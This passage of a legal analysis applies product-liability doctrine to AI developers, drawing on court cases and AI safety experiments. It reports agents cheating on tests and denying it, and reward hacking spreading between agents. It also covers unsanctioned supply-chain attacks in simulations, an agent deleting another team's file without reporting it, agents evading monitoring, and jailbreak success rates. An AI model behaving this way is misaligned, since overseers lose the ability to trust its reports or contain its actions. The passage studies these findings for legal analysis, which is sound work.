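In New York, a manufacturer that defeats a design claim may still have to defend its warnings. The New York Court of Appeals considered such a case in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), after 17-year-old Luis Liriano lost a hand and part of a forearm in a supermarket's meat grinder. Hobart had sold the grinder with a safety guard in or before 1961, and the supermarket had removed the guard. Bowbeer and Killoran (1999) add that Hobart had attached it with three rivets, which someone had to destroy to remove it. The guard had stayed on for more than thirty years.

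In 1962, Hobart started putting warnings on new grinders against removing the guard, and it later learned that customers were removing guards. A federal appeals court asked the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, whether the *Robinson* rule prevented a claim over the lack of a warning on Liriano's machine. The state court said it did not, finding the reasons for limiting design claims weaker or absent when the issue is a warning.

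The case then went back to the federal court. Hobart argued that anyone can see the danger of putting a hand in a meat grinder. According to Bowbeer and Killoran, the court replied that a warning can point out a danger and also tell workers that a guard exists and that they should not use the machine without it. The court let the jury infer that the missing warning had caused the injury, which left Hobart to prove otherwise.

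Bowbeer and Killoran, one of whom was a senior lawyer at the manufacturer 3M, call this a "strange new duty". They point out that Liriano could not read English and that an earlier label, which told users to keep their fingers out, was missing by the time of the accident. Their objection about causation is strong, though a label with a picture might have helped. The jury assigned 5% of the liability to Hobart and 95% to the supermarket. A partial retrial then assigned a third of the responsibility to Liriano.

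*Liriano* fits cases where a deployer leaves out a safeguard without knowing it exists. Suppose a developer offers a tool that makes an agent ask a person before taking risky actions, but a small company builds its agent without that tool. The company may know that agents make mistakes but not that a simple protection is available, so a warning would be useful.

### Criminal misuse

In 1993 terrorists exploded a bomb under the World Trade Center, killing six people. The center's owner sued three companies over fertilizer ingredients that the terrorists had allegedly used. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the case before trial in *Port Authority of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp.* (1999).

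The owner had a strong argument about design. A 1968 patent described how to stop ammonium nitrate, one of the ingredients, from detonating by adding 5 to 10% of another fertilizer at little extra cost. Anyone could use the process for free from 1985. At this stage the court had to assume all of this was true.

The court still ruled against the owner, for several reasons. The fertilizer was not explosive until the terrorists mixed it with other chemicals, and the manufacturers had no control over it after sale. Making a bomb had nothing to do with the product's purpose. The court also found that the manufacturers could not reasonably have foreseen the attack from one accident about fifty years earlier, one American bombing almost thirty years earlier and scattered incidents abroad. It found that the terrorists' own acts broke the chain of causation.

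New York law led to the same result even if the crime was foreseeable. The Third Circuit cited a case in which someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules and returned them to a store's shelves. The manufacturer had no duty to switch to a form of the drug that was harder to tamper with, even though a similar poisoning had happened four years earlier.

A developer sued over a jailbreak would cite the fertilizer case, since both cases involve a criminal misusing a product with many lawful uses. But the terrorists had to add chemicals and build the bomb themselves, while the user in Case C adds only words and the chatbot supplies the dangerous instructions. Judge Hoeveler, who agreed with the result in the fertilizer case, warned that it rested on the lack of foreseeability, which he called a "slender and temporal reed". Jailbreaks are common and well known, so that reasoning gives a chatbot's developer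 little help today.

A court could still decide that a person who chooses to hurt somebody is the only legal cause of the injury. The fertilizer case also fits open-weight models better than hosted ones, because the developer of a hosted model keeps control of it and may be able to stop misuse as it happens.

Courts have been more willing to hold a supplier liable when it knows about a particular customer's wrongdoing. Fuchsberg's dissent in *Robinson* cites *Suchomajcz v. Hummel Chemical Co.* as imposing liability for a negligent failure to warn. The defendant had supplied chemicals to a maker of firecracker kits and knew that the kits were being sold in violation of a federal injunction. That knowledge was much more specific than knowing that some buyers of fertilizer might build bombs.

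This distinction could matter for hosted models. Every developer knows that some users have criminal plans, but a developer that hosts its model may also learn from its logs that one account repeatedly asks for help with attacks, or that one customer is selling a tool for fraud. If the developer continues to serve that user, it looks more like the chemical supplier than the fertilizer companies.

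### A distracted driver and Tesla's software

Misuse can be careless rather than criminal. According to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report on *Benavides v. Tesla*, George McGee was driving a Tesla with its Autopilot software on in April 2019. While he was bending down to pick up a phone, the car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

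In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would be about $129 million. They mainly argued that the punitive award was too high and would discourage useful innovation.

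The verdict shows that a jury can hold a software maker partly responsible even when a driver has plainly stopped paying attention. It does not bind other courts, and the appeal could still change the result. The case most resembles over-reliance on an AI system, such as when an office worker stops checking what an agent is doing. It is less relevant to jailbreaks, because McGee was not trying to trick the software into doing something dangerous. OpenAI has argued misuse in *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide.

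### Is a model a component?

Many products become dangerous only when somebody combines them with something else. Section 5 of the 1998 Restatement covers companies that supply components. The Third Circuit, referring to a draft of that Restatement, explained that such a company is generally liable only if the component itself is defective or the company substantially participated in designing the finished product.

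The court relied on *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell*, a New Jersey case about a tank in a system for decaffeinating coffee. The maker knew from the designs that the tank would need safety devices once installed. Hot water and carbon overflowed and injured a worker, but the maker was not liable because the tank itself was not defective and the company assembling the system was responsible for adding the devices.

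The rule for warnings is similar. Faegre Drinker's *A Component Part Supplier's Duty to Warn* explains that, under a comment on section 5, a supplier generally has to warn only about the risks of its own product, not those of the system that contains it.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Air and Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019) went further for claims under maritime law. The defendants had made pumps, blowers and turbines for Navy ships. This equipment needed asbestos insulation or asbestos parts to work as intended, but the manufacturers delivered it without the asbestos and argued that they were responsible only for the "bare metal". By six votes to three, the Court held that a manufacturer must warn if three conditions are met, which SCOTUSblog's *Air and Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* sets out:

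1. The product requires another part.
2. The manufacturer knows, or has reason to know, that the combined product is likely to be dangerous when people use it as intended.
3. The manufacturer has no reason to believe that users will realize the danger.

The Supreme Court took a middle course, rejecting both the manufacturers' defense and a broader duty based on foreseeability alone, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects Asbestos Defendants "Bare Metal Defense" in Maritime Cases* (2019). The Federalist Society notes that maritime law has a special concern for the welfare of sailors, so courts may not follow the decision in cases about injuries on land.

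A general-purpose model resembles a component when another company builds it into an agent or an app. The deployer chooses the tools, writes the instructions and decides what the product is for, and the developer may know none of this. But unlike a motor, which works in much the same way in every product, a model may determine what the whole product does next. In many apps, the model produces nearly all of the important behavior. A developer that offers its own chatbot to the public is selling the finished product, so the component rule does not protect it.

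Even if a court treats the model as a component, the developer is liable for defects in the model itself. As under the 2024 directive, the same failure in many different agents would suggest that the defect is in the model. If only one badly designed agent disables safety devices, the developer can compare itself to the maker of the coffee tank. Testing the model in several different agents would help a court tell these situations apart.

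The developer could also lose the protection of section 5 by helping to design the agent. Publishing general documentation is unlikely to count as substantial participation, but sending engineers to help a customer choose tools and permissions might. The answer is less clear when the developer runs the model on its own servers. It then keeps operating part of the customer's product, but it usually runs the same model for everyone and does not design any particular customer's agent.

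The *DeVries* rule could apply to only some models. A chatbot does not need a connection to a boiler to work, so it does not meet the rule's first condition. A model sold specifically to operate computers needs access to a computer, and its developer may know that this combination is dangerous in ways customers do not expect. A court willing to apply the decision outside maritime law could then require a warning.

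### The facts that decide these cases

A manufacturer may escape liability even for an alteration it could foresee. Reed-Prentice knew what its customer was doing and still won, and Brown lost even though a jury could have found the alteration foreseeable. In New Jersey, a manufacturer is liable for an alteration only if it was foreseeable and the injured person shows that a better design would probably have prevented the accident. How easily the safeguard came off is important evidence on the second point. A guard that a user can remove in seconds is easier to criticize than one held on by rivets, provided that a stronger guard would have stopped the person who removed it.

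Whether the maker invited the change is likely to matter more for AI than it did for factory machines. Developers publish weights partly so that others can fine-tune them, and they sell hosted models for people to build into agents. The diet company in Case B did what the developer of an open-weight model would normally expect and encourage. The developer can therefore only weakly argue that ordinary fine-tuning is abuse, though it can still argue that the original model had no defect. Its position is stronger if someone deliberately removed the model's refusals in breach of the license.

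Courts also look at who could have prevented the harm, and in Case A that is mainly the firm that built the agent. The boiler's manufacturer could rely on *Robinson*, since it sold a boiler with a working safeguard that somebody else's product then disabled. The model's developer could not rely on *Robinson* so easily, because nobody altered the model and connecting it to tools was an intended use, so the developer's best defense is the component rule.

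The older decisions fit Case C least well. The courts that protected Reed-Prentice and the fertilizer companies emphasized that those manufacturers had given up control of their products. The chatbot's developer still had control when the user tried one wording after another, and it could have blocked the conversation or suspended the account. A court may still blame only the user for the attack. But if it holds the developer responsible, the strongest reason will probably be that the developer could have stopped the misuse while it was happening.

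## Experiments on what released models can be made to do

Whether a developer could have foreseen a harmful behavior and whether a safer design was available are largely questions of fact. Both sides would call engineers to testify on these questions in a case about a molding machine or a gas heater, but much of the evidence about an AI model will come from experiments in which researchers run the released model many times and count how often it does something harmful.

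### How much tools and prompting add

Researchers have known for several years that outsiders can get much more out of a finished model than its first tests suggest. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviews five kinds of improvement: tools, better prompting, scaffolding, picking the best of several answers, and generating data for further training. It expresses each improvement as the extra computing power a developer would have needed in training to get the same result. For example, if a web browser raises a model's score from 50 to 60, and a model trained with five times the computing power would score 60 without a browser, the browser counts as a fivefold increase in training computing power.

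In a 2023 paper, Davidson and colleagues surveyed ways to improve AI models after their initial training. Most of the improvements were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and a gain on one kind of task may not carry over to another. For a court, the paper's date may matter more than its exact numbers, because a developer that released a model after 2023 can hardly claim that nobody expected customers to extend the model's capabilities.

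The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has since measured such gains directly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares the strongest models in a minimal agent program with the strongest models in the best scaffolds outsiders had built. On SWE-bench, a public set of software engineering tasks, the gap was widest in late 2024, when scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%. The gap later narrowed, but AISI could not tell whether this was because scaffolding had become less useful, the tasks had become too easy, or scaffold builders had not yet caught up with the newest models.

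AISI's staff also spent two weeks improving the scaffold around one leading model, which raised the model's success rate on a set of cybersecurity tasks by nearly 10 percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model could succeed on a quarter of the tasks while processing about 13% as much text as it needed with an unoptimized one. Two weeks is a modest effort for a company that spends months training a model, so a plaintiff could argue that reasonable testing before release includes a serious attempt at scaffolding. The earlier experiment with GPT-5.4-mini strengthens that argument, because other AI systems built the scaffold.

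These results measure ability, and a higher score on programming tasks is not a defect. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test closer to Case A, in which the agent disables a boiler's safety cut-off. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, AISI gave it cybersecurity exercises and watched whether it would attack targets outside them. It did so more often than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. Its attacks included supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on.

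Another AI simulated the whole environment, so nobody was harmed, but the model may behave differently with real computers. AISI also switched off the separate programs that OpenAI uses to block this kind of activity. The results therefore show what the model tends to do, and the complete product would presumably do it less often. A developer that learns of such a result before release will still find it hard to argue that the behavior was unforeseeable.

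Other testers have found similar tendencies in many companies' models. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, that all five cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. Anthropic (2026) ran simulations designed to bring out harmful behavior in its own models and those of five other developers. In September, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, surveyed the evidence in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) and concluded that agents often cheat, sometimes after explicit instructions not to.

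By late 2026, then, a developer could foresee that an agent with a target might tamper with a check that blocked it. This is harder to claim about a developer that released a model in 2023, before any of these tests.

### Agents that copy one another

Some behavior appears only when several agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that pass an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task properly. The 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of them built on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

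Each agent received a programming problem and a set of tests for its code. One test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. Agents had instructions not to write code just to satisfy the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. They could therefore pass every test only by breaking these rules.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Of the agents that saw a record of their teammates' work containing a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated. When the record contained only honest work, 4% did. The effect varied between models. With one accepted cheat in the record, gpt-4.1 cheated in 86% of cases instead of 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra in 58% instead of 17%.

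All of these models had fixed weights, so this is an unusually clear case of revealed behavior. A developer that tested gpt-5.6-luna one agent at a time would have seen a fairly well-behaved model, but a company that put sixteen copies in a team with a shared record could have seen most of them break the rules. Sometimes a tiny change in wording was enough to prompt cheating. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen any cheat.

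The experiments also tested several remedies that a deployer might try. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came before anybody had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, and 82% when it was labeled "accepted". Vaid recommends, but did not test, marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. For a firm that builds teams of agents, this is a specific and probably cheap alternative design.

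These results may not generalize far. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated on the first problem, compared with 2% of the others, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. Most of the effect also disappeared when a new agent took over with only its predecessor's written notes.

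Groups of agents have caused trouble outside experiments too. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents used an unauthorized message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that nobody yet knows how strongly the behavior spread from agent to agent. Agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat.

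### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model in ways that have little to do with the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure computer code without mentioning the flaws. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by giving dangerous advice or arguing that AI should enslave people. On eight questions the researchers selected, about 20% of its answers were of this kind, while none of the original model's were.

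The researchers then changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the broad change in behavior did not appear. The model seems to have learned something more general from the first set of examples, perhaps the idea of an assistant that harms its users.

Later experiments produced the same effect in other ways. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on narrow sets of bad medical, financial or sports advice, and some of their models gave harmful answers up to 40% of the time. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models to cheat on small, harmless tasks and found that GPT-4.1 also began to misbehave in unrelated ways.

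A company that fine-tunes a model should therefore know by now that this can change the model's behavior well beyond the subject of the training data. But these training sets all contained some bad conduct, unlike the coaching records in Case B. The user in Case B would get more help from research showing that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training.

Betley and colleagues found the problem by asking the model a short list of questions. The diet company could have done much the same before it released its app, and a few messages about dizzy spells might have been enough to reveal the problem. Retesting will not catch everything, though. In one of the experiments, the bad behavior appeared only when the prompt contained a particular phrase.

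A developer can cause a similar problem during its own training. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) describes a model that learned to cheat on real coding exercises and then did worse on all six measures of other misbehavior. The researchers had first given it documents about cheating, so a model without them might learn to cheat more slowly or not at all. As a remedy, they added one line to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable there. They think this worked because the model no longer connected cheating with being a bad assistant.

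Adding one line of text costs almost nothing, so it is attractive as an alternative design. But it does not stop the cheating itself, and a commentator on the paper objects that a measure that depends on a prompt's wording is not a real fix. A developer that released a model before this research came out could also argue that nobody had thought of it yet.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

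Since people can train the refusals out of an open-weight model, some researchers have tried to keep models from ever learning the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats.

The filtered models did much worse than unfiltered ones on questions about the subject and about as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text that had been filtered out, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing power used in training. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so the protection is weaker once a model has a search tool.

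Users cannot switch off the filtering of training data as they can the chatbot filter in the worked example, so it is a better alternative for an injured person to propose against an open-weight developer. AISI describes the evidence for this method as early and its precision as unclear. The experiment also used much smaller models than the leading ones. Filtering suits specialized knowledge better than general habits. No one could remove the material that taught a model to be encouraging, which is roughly what went wrong in Case B.

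### How well safeguards hold and what they cost

By December 2025, AISI's experts had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works for a wide range of forbidden requests. The answers they got this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

AISI compared how long an expert needed to get past the safeguards of two systems, released six months apart, on requests related to biological weapons. The first took 10 minutes and the second more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The comparison covers only one pair of systems, in the category that companies defend most heavily, and AISI found safeguards in other categories much easier to break. It expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts did.

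The extra hours matter to a court only if they would have stopped the person who caused the injury. Brown could not show this about the different thread in the gas heater case. A bystander in Case C would need evidence of how long the user kept trying, which chat logs may provide.

Developers have published some figures on the drawbacks of their safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested programs that screen what users send to Anthropic's Claude models and what the models send back. On 10,000 artificial attack prompts, the screening cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It also refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's researchers report a version that needs much less computation and refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

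These figures are close to those in the worked example, where the chatbot held a billion conversations a year and each wrongful refusal cost users $0.10. If the measured rates carried over, the first version would wrongly refuse 3.8 million conversations a year, costing users $380,000, and the second would wrongly refuse 500,000, costing them $50,000. The improvement took about a year, so whether leaving out a filter was reasonable could depend on the release date. Anthropic measured these rates on its own product, and another company's customers might trigger the filter more often.

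Safeguards can have drawbacks other than refusals. Anthropic sells the same weights under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different cybersecurity safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post, reports that in Anthropic's own results the safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of computer work, even though the affected tasks had nothing to do with hacking. Because the weights are identical, the comparison isolates the effect of the safeguards unusually well. But it covers only one benchmark, and nobody has worked out what five points are worth to customers or how many injuries the safeguards prevent.

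A test that counts only harmful answers would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also measures whether models answer harmless requests. The index combines four public tests with one that uses common adversarial techniques. Because it measures usefulness as well as harm, such an index suits the risk-utility test better than a table of jailbreak rates.

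### A competitor's lower failure rate

An injured person may not know how to build a safer model but may be able to point to one that another company already sells. In July 2026 the research organization FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to measure the cost of making them reliably assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that an attacker could get past the safeguards of either Gemini 3.1 Pro or Grok 4.5 for less than $300, but that those of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 held. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting entirely of defenses that competing developers already use.

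That comes close to what section 2(b) requires, since a defense that several companies use in their products is plainly feasible. It is also more specific than a ranking. A jury could ask whether the defendant had each listed defense and, if not, why.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker covers many more models, and three of its results for models released on November 17 and 18 show how a comparison might look.

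| Model | Cheated on ordinary tasks | Safeguard failed, chemical weapons | Safeguard failed, biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The last two columns give the chance that one attempted jailbreak succeeds. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan tested for cheating with 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent was supposed to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting this. This resembles Case A, where the agent also reached its target in a way that harmed someone else.

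Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. The two came out a day apart, so Google cannot argue that the lower rate was not yet achievable when it released Gemini 4 Neon. Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash ranked lowest, cheating in 50.9% and 62.8% of runs. Differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller ones might be. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a margin of error from 1.2% to 7.8%.

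A developer with a high rate could reply that a failure rate is a result, not a design. OpenAI's low rate might come from training data, a reward system or a filter, and an injured person who cannot identify the cause may not have identified an alternative that the defendant could have adopted. American courts let plaintiffs use competing products as evidence, but jurors can usually see how a competitor's machine guard works, while the reason a competitor's model fails less often may be harder to see.

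A model might also cheat less because it gives up more easily, is slower or is more expensive. The comparison is fair only between products that do similar work at a similar price. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra may not be interchangeable, just as the New York court found that light and regular cigarettes were not. But a developer would have to prove that its customers need whatever makes the model cheat.

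The best model in one test can be mediocre in another. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives two Google models the lowest failure rates against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Across 15 different attacks, the chance that at least one would succeed was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Google could answer a claim about cheating by showing that its engineers had focused on a different danger.

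Rankings of models can also change with the set-up. In Vaid's experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A court would also want to know who did the testing. Gray Swan funds its own public tests but, according to Faisal, sells private evaluations to AI developers.

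These replies weaken the evidence but don't defeat it. AISI found almost no relation between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. In data from a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in resistance. AISI judged that resistance depended mostly on how much effort and money a company had put into its defenses. If that is right, a large gap between two similar products usually reflects a choice that the weaker company could have made differently. A plaintiff can probably best use a competitor's rate to show that improvement was possible, and then have experts search the developer's records for the particular measure it left out. In California, where the developer has to justify its design, the gap alone might make that hard to do.

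Under the 2024 directive, low failure rates across several competing chatbots would help to show how much safety the public is entitled to expect.

### From a failure rate to one injury

Laboratory tests focus on situations where models are likely to fail, so failure rates can be much higher in tests than in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained a serious case of an agent misrepresenting its success, and about 2% contained a serious attempt to evade monitoring. These behaviors differ from those Vaid and Gray Swan counted, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that a 50% rate in a test is weak evidence of how often customers encounter the problem.

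A court has to decide about a single use of a model, but even a realistic success rate describes a large number of uses. Comparing two models' rates can help. At the rates in the chemical weapons results, if 1,000 people each made one attempt, about 57 would succeed with Gemini 4 Neon and 14 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The safer model would have prevented about 75% of the successes, so it would more likely than not have prevented any particular one.

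That conclusion changes if people keep trying. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Attempts | Chance of success at 5.7% per attempt | Chance of success at 1.4% per attempt | Share of successes the safer model prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7% | 1.4% | 75% |
| 10 | 44% | 13% | 70% |
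| 50 | 95% | 51% | 47% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 76% | 24% |

A bystander hurt by a user who tried twice could rely on the comparison with the safer model. If the user had been prepared to try 100 times, the safer model would probably have failed too, and the bystander would lose on causation even though the model used had the worse design. Real attempts are not independent, because people learn from failures. A developer can also suspend an account long before the hundredth try. A court would also need to know how many attempts the user would have made, but the logs record attempts only up to the first success.

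Testing the events of the case itself is usually better. In Case A, experts could connect the firm's agent to a simulated boiler, give it the same target and run it 100 times, then repeat the test with other models in the same scaffold. If the original model disabled the cut-off in 60 runs and the others in two or three, the model would be the more likely source of the problem. If every model disabled it in about 60 runs, the experts would look at the scaffold. Vaid's experiments used this method when they changed only one line of the shared record.

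Such a test requires the exact version of the model, its settings and a full record of its inputs. The developer of a hosted model may have replaced that version long before trial, so the injured person would have to ask early for it to be preserved. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model, so claims over open-weight models are easier to prove in this respect.

Testing a model cannot establish every fact about an injury. AISI notes that its jailbreak results do not show whether the answers were accurate or whether a novice could use them. In Case C, the instructions worked, but the developer could argue that the user would have found the same instructions on a website if the model had refused. The bystander would need evidence about the user to rebut that argument.

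## Lawsuits over chatbots already in use

A judge may have to decide whether an AI system is a product before a jury hears evidence such as failure rates. If it is not, strict liability does not apply, and the injured person has to sue for negligence or under some other law. The EU's 2024 directive settles this question in its text. American courts are deciding it case by case, and many of their decisions so far concern social media and ride-hailing apps.

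### Whether software is a product

Section 19 of the 1998 Restatement defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, are products when their distribution and use are similar enough to those of tangible goods. Services are not products. According to *The platform is the product*, a SCOCAblog essay on California law, the traditional reason for excluding them is that a service provider usually deals directly with each customer, which makes negligence easier to prove than it is against a distant factory.

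Courts have reached different answers about apps, sometimes about the same one:

| Software | Court | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook as a whole | California state court, 2023 | Closer to a service |
| Particular functions of social media platforms | Federal court in California, 2023 | Can be products |
| Snapchat | California state court, *Neville v. Snap* | Too unsettled to dismiss the claims |
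| Snapchat | Federal court applying California law | Not a product |
| Uber's app | Two California courts | A service |
| Uber's app | Federal court applying California law | A product |
| Lyft's app | Florida state court, 2022 | A product |

Whether an app or platform counts as a product depends partly on how the plaintiff describes the claim. The judge in the Facebook case looked at the whole platform and did not consider whether its recommendation algorithm might be a product. The federal judge in the second case examined the platforms' functions separately. In the Lyft case, a driver hit the plaintiff, who blamed the app for distracting the driver, so the claim had little to do with the ride as a service.

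SCOCAblog argues that a social media company is a manufacturer because it builds one system and distributes it to billions of people, however differently they use it. A hammer is still a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture. The argument is stronger for chatbots in one respect, because the developer's own weights produce a chatbot's answers, while other users write the posts on Instagram. "Product" also seems a better label for a chatbot than "service". A developer could argue that a chatbot provides a service because it adapts to each person, as a counselor does, but nobody at the company does the adapting, and every user gets the same weights.

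### Character A.I. and the death of Sewell Setzer

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, concerned Character A.I., an app whose chatbots play characters. Sewell Setzer III started using it in April 2023, when he was 14. According to his mother, Megan Garcia, he became addicted within a couple of months and talked mostly to chatbots based on *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after a last exchange with one of them. The app was rated for ages 12 and up at the time.

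These facts come from Garcia's complaint. In May 2025 the judge was ruling on Character Technologies' request to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim. The ruling therefore shows what a plaintiff may try to prove against a chatbot company, but the judge did not decide whether the app was defective or caused the death.

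American courts generally do not treat ideas as products. They had refused, for instance, to apply strict liability to a video game that allegedly inspired a stabbing. The judge in *Garcia* kept this rule but held that Character A.I. was a product for claims arising from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included having no age checks, no way to report problems and no setting to exclude indecent content. Garcia also objected to chatbots with human mannerisms, such as stuttering to seem nervous. Some of her complaints concerned what the chatbots had said about sex and suicide, but the judge reasoned that the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible.

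Lawyers have read the ruling in different ways. The title of Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* suggests a broad change, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open. The order holds that the app is a product, but only for some claims and at an early stage of one case.

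The distinction between app and ideas is hard to apply to a model's weights. A missing age check is plainly part of the app. A tendency to encourage despair appears only in words, but it comes from how the company trained the model. The judge did not have to classify such a tendency, because Garcia could point to features around the model. The difficulty hardly arises in Case A, where an agent disables a boiler's cut-off, because the agent's action injures the resident, who never reads its output. In Case C, the developer could argue that the chatbot supplied only information, so the bystander would have to base the claim on a weak safeguard.

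Character Technologies also relied on the First Amendment. The judge allowed it to assert its users' right to receive speech but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had not explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. If a court decided on a fuller record that the output was speech, it might bar claims about what a chatbot says but allow claims about age checks.

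The warning claim also survived. The defendants objected that Garcia had not described any habit of monitoring her son's technology or reading warnings, but the judge knew of no authority that required her to do so. It was enough for Garcia to allege that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. When a child uses a chatbot, the person who needs the warning may therefore be a parent who never uses it.

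Google was also a defendant, and the judge let Garcia pursue it as the maker of a component, the model. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, lists the allegations behind this claim, including that the model originated at Google and that Google "substantially participated in integrating its models" into the app. Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed Character A.I.

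This part of the ruling is relevant to any developer whose model another company builds into its own service. The allegation that Google took part in the integration probably matters most, because substantial participation in integration is one of the two grounds on which section 5 of the Restatement makes a component supplier liable. A developer that only sold access to a model would be harder to hold liable on that ground. *Garcia* offers even less guidance on open-weight models, since Character Technologies ran the chatbot itself and could change it at any time. The diet company in Case B is in a similar position to Character Technologies, but the developer whose weights it downloaded did nothing comparable to Google's alleged role in the integration.

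The parties in *Garcia* announced a settlement in January 2026, before the court ruled on the merits. A settlement does not resolve whether there was a defect or causation, and companies sometimes settle even when they have a strong defense, to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial. Other judges can adopt the reasoning of the May 2025 order, but they do not have to follow it.

### A jury verdict on "design or operation"

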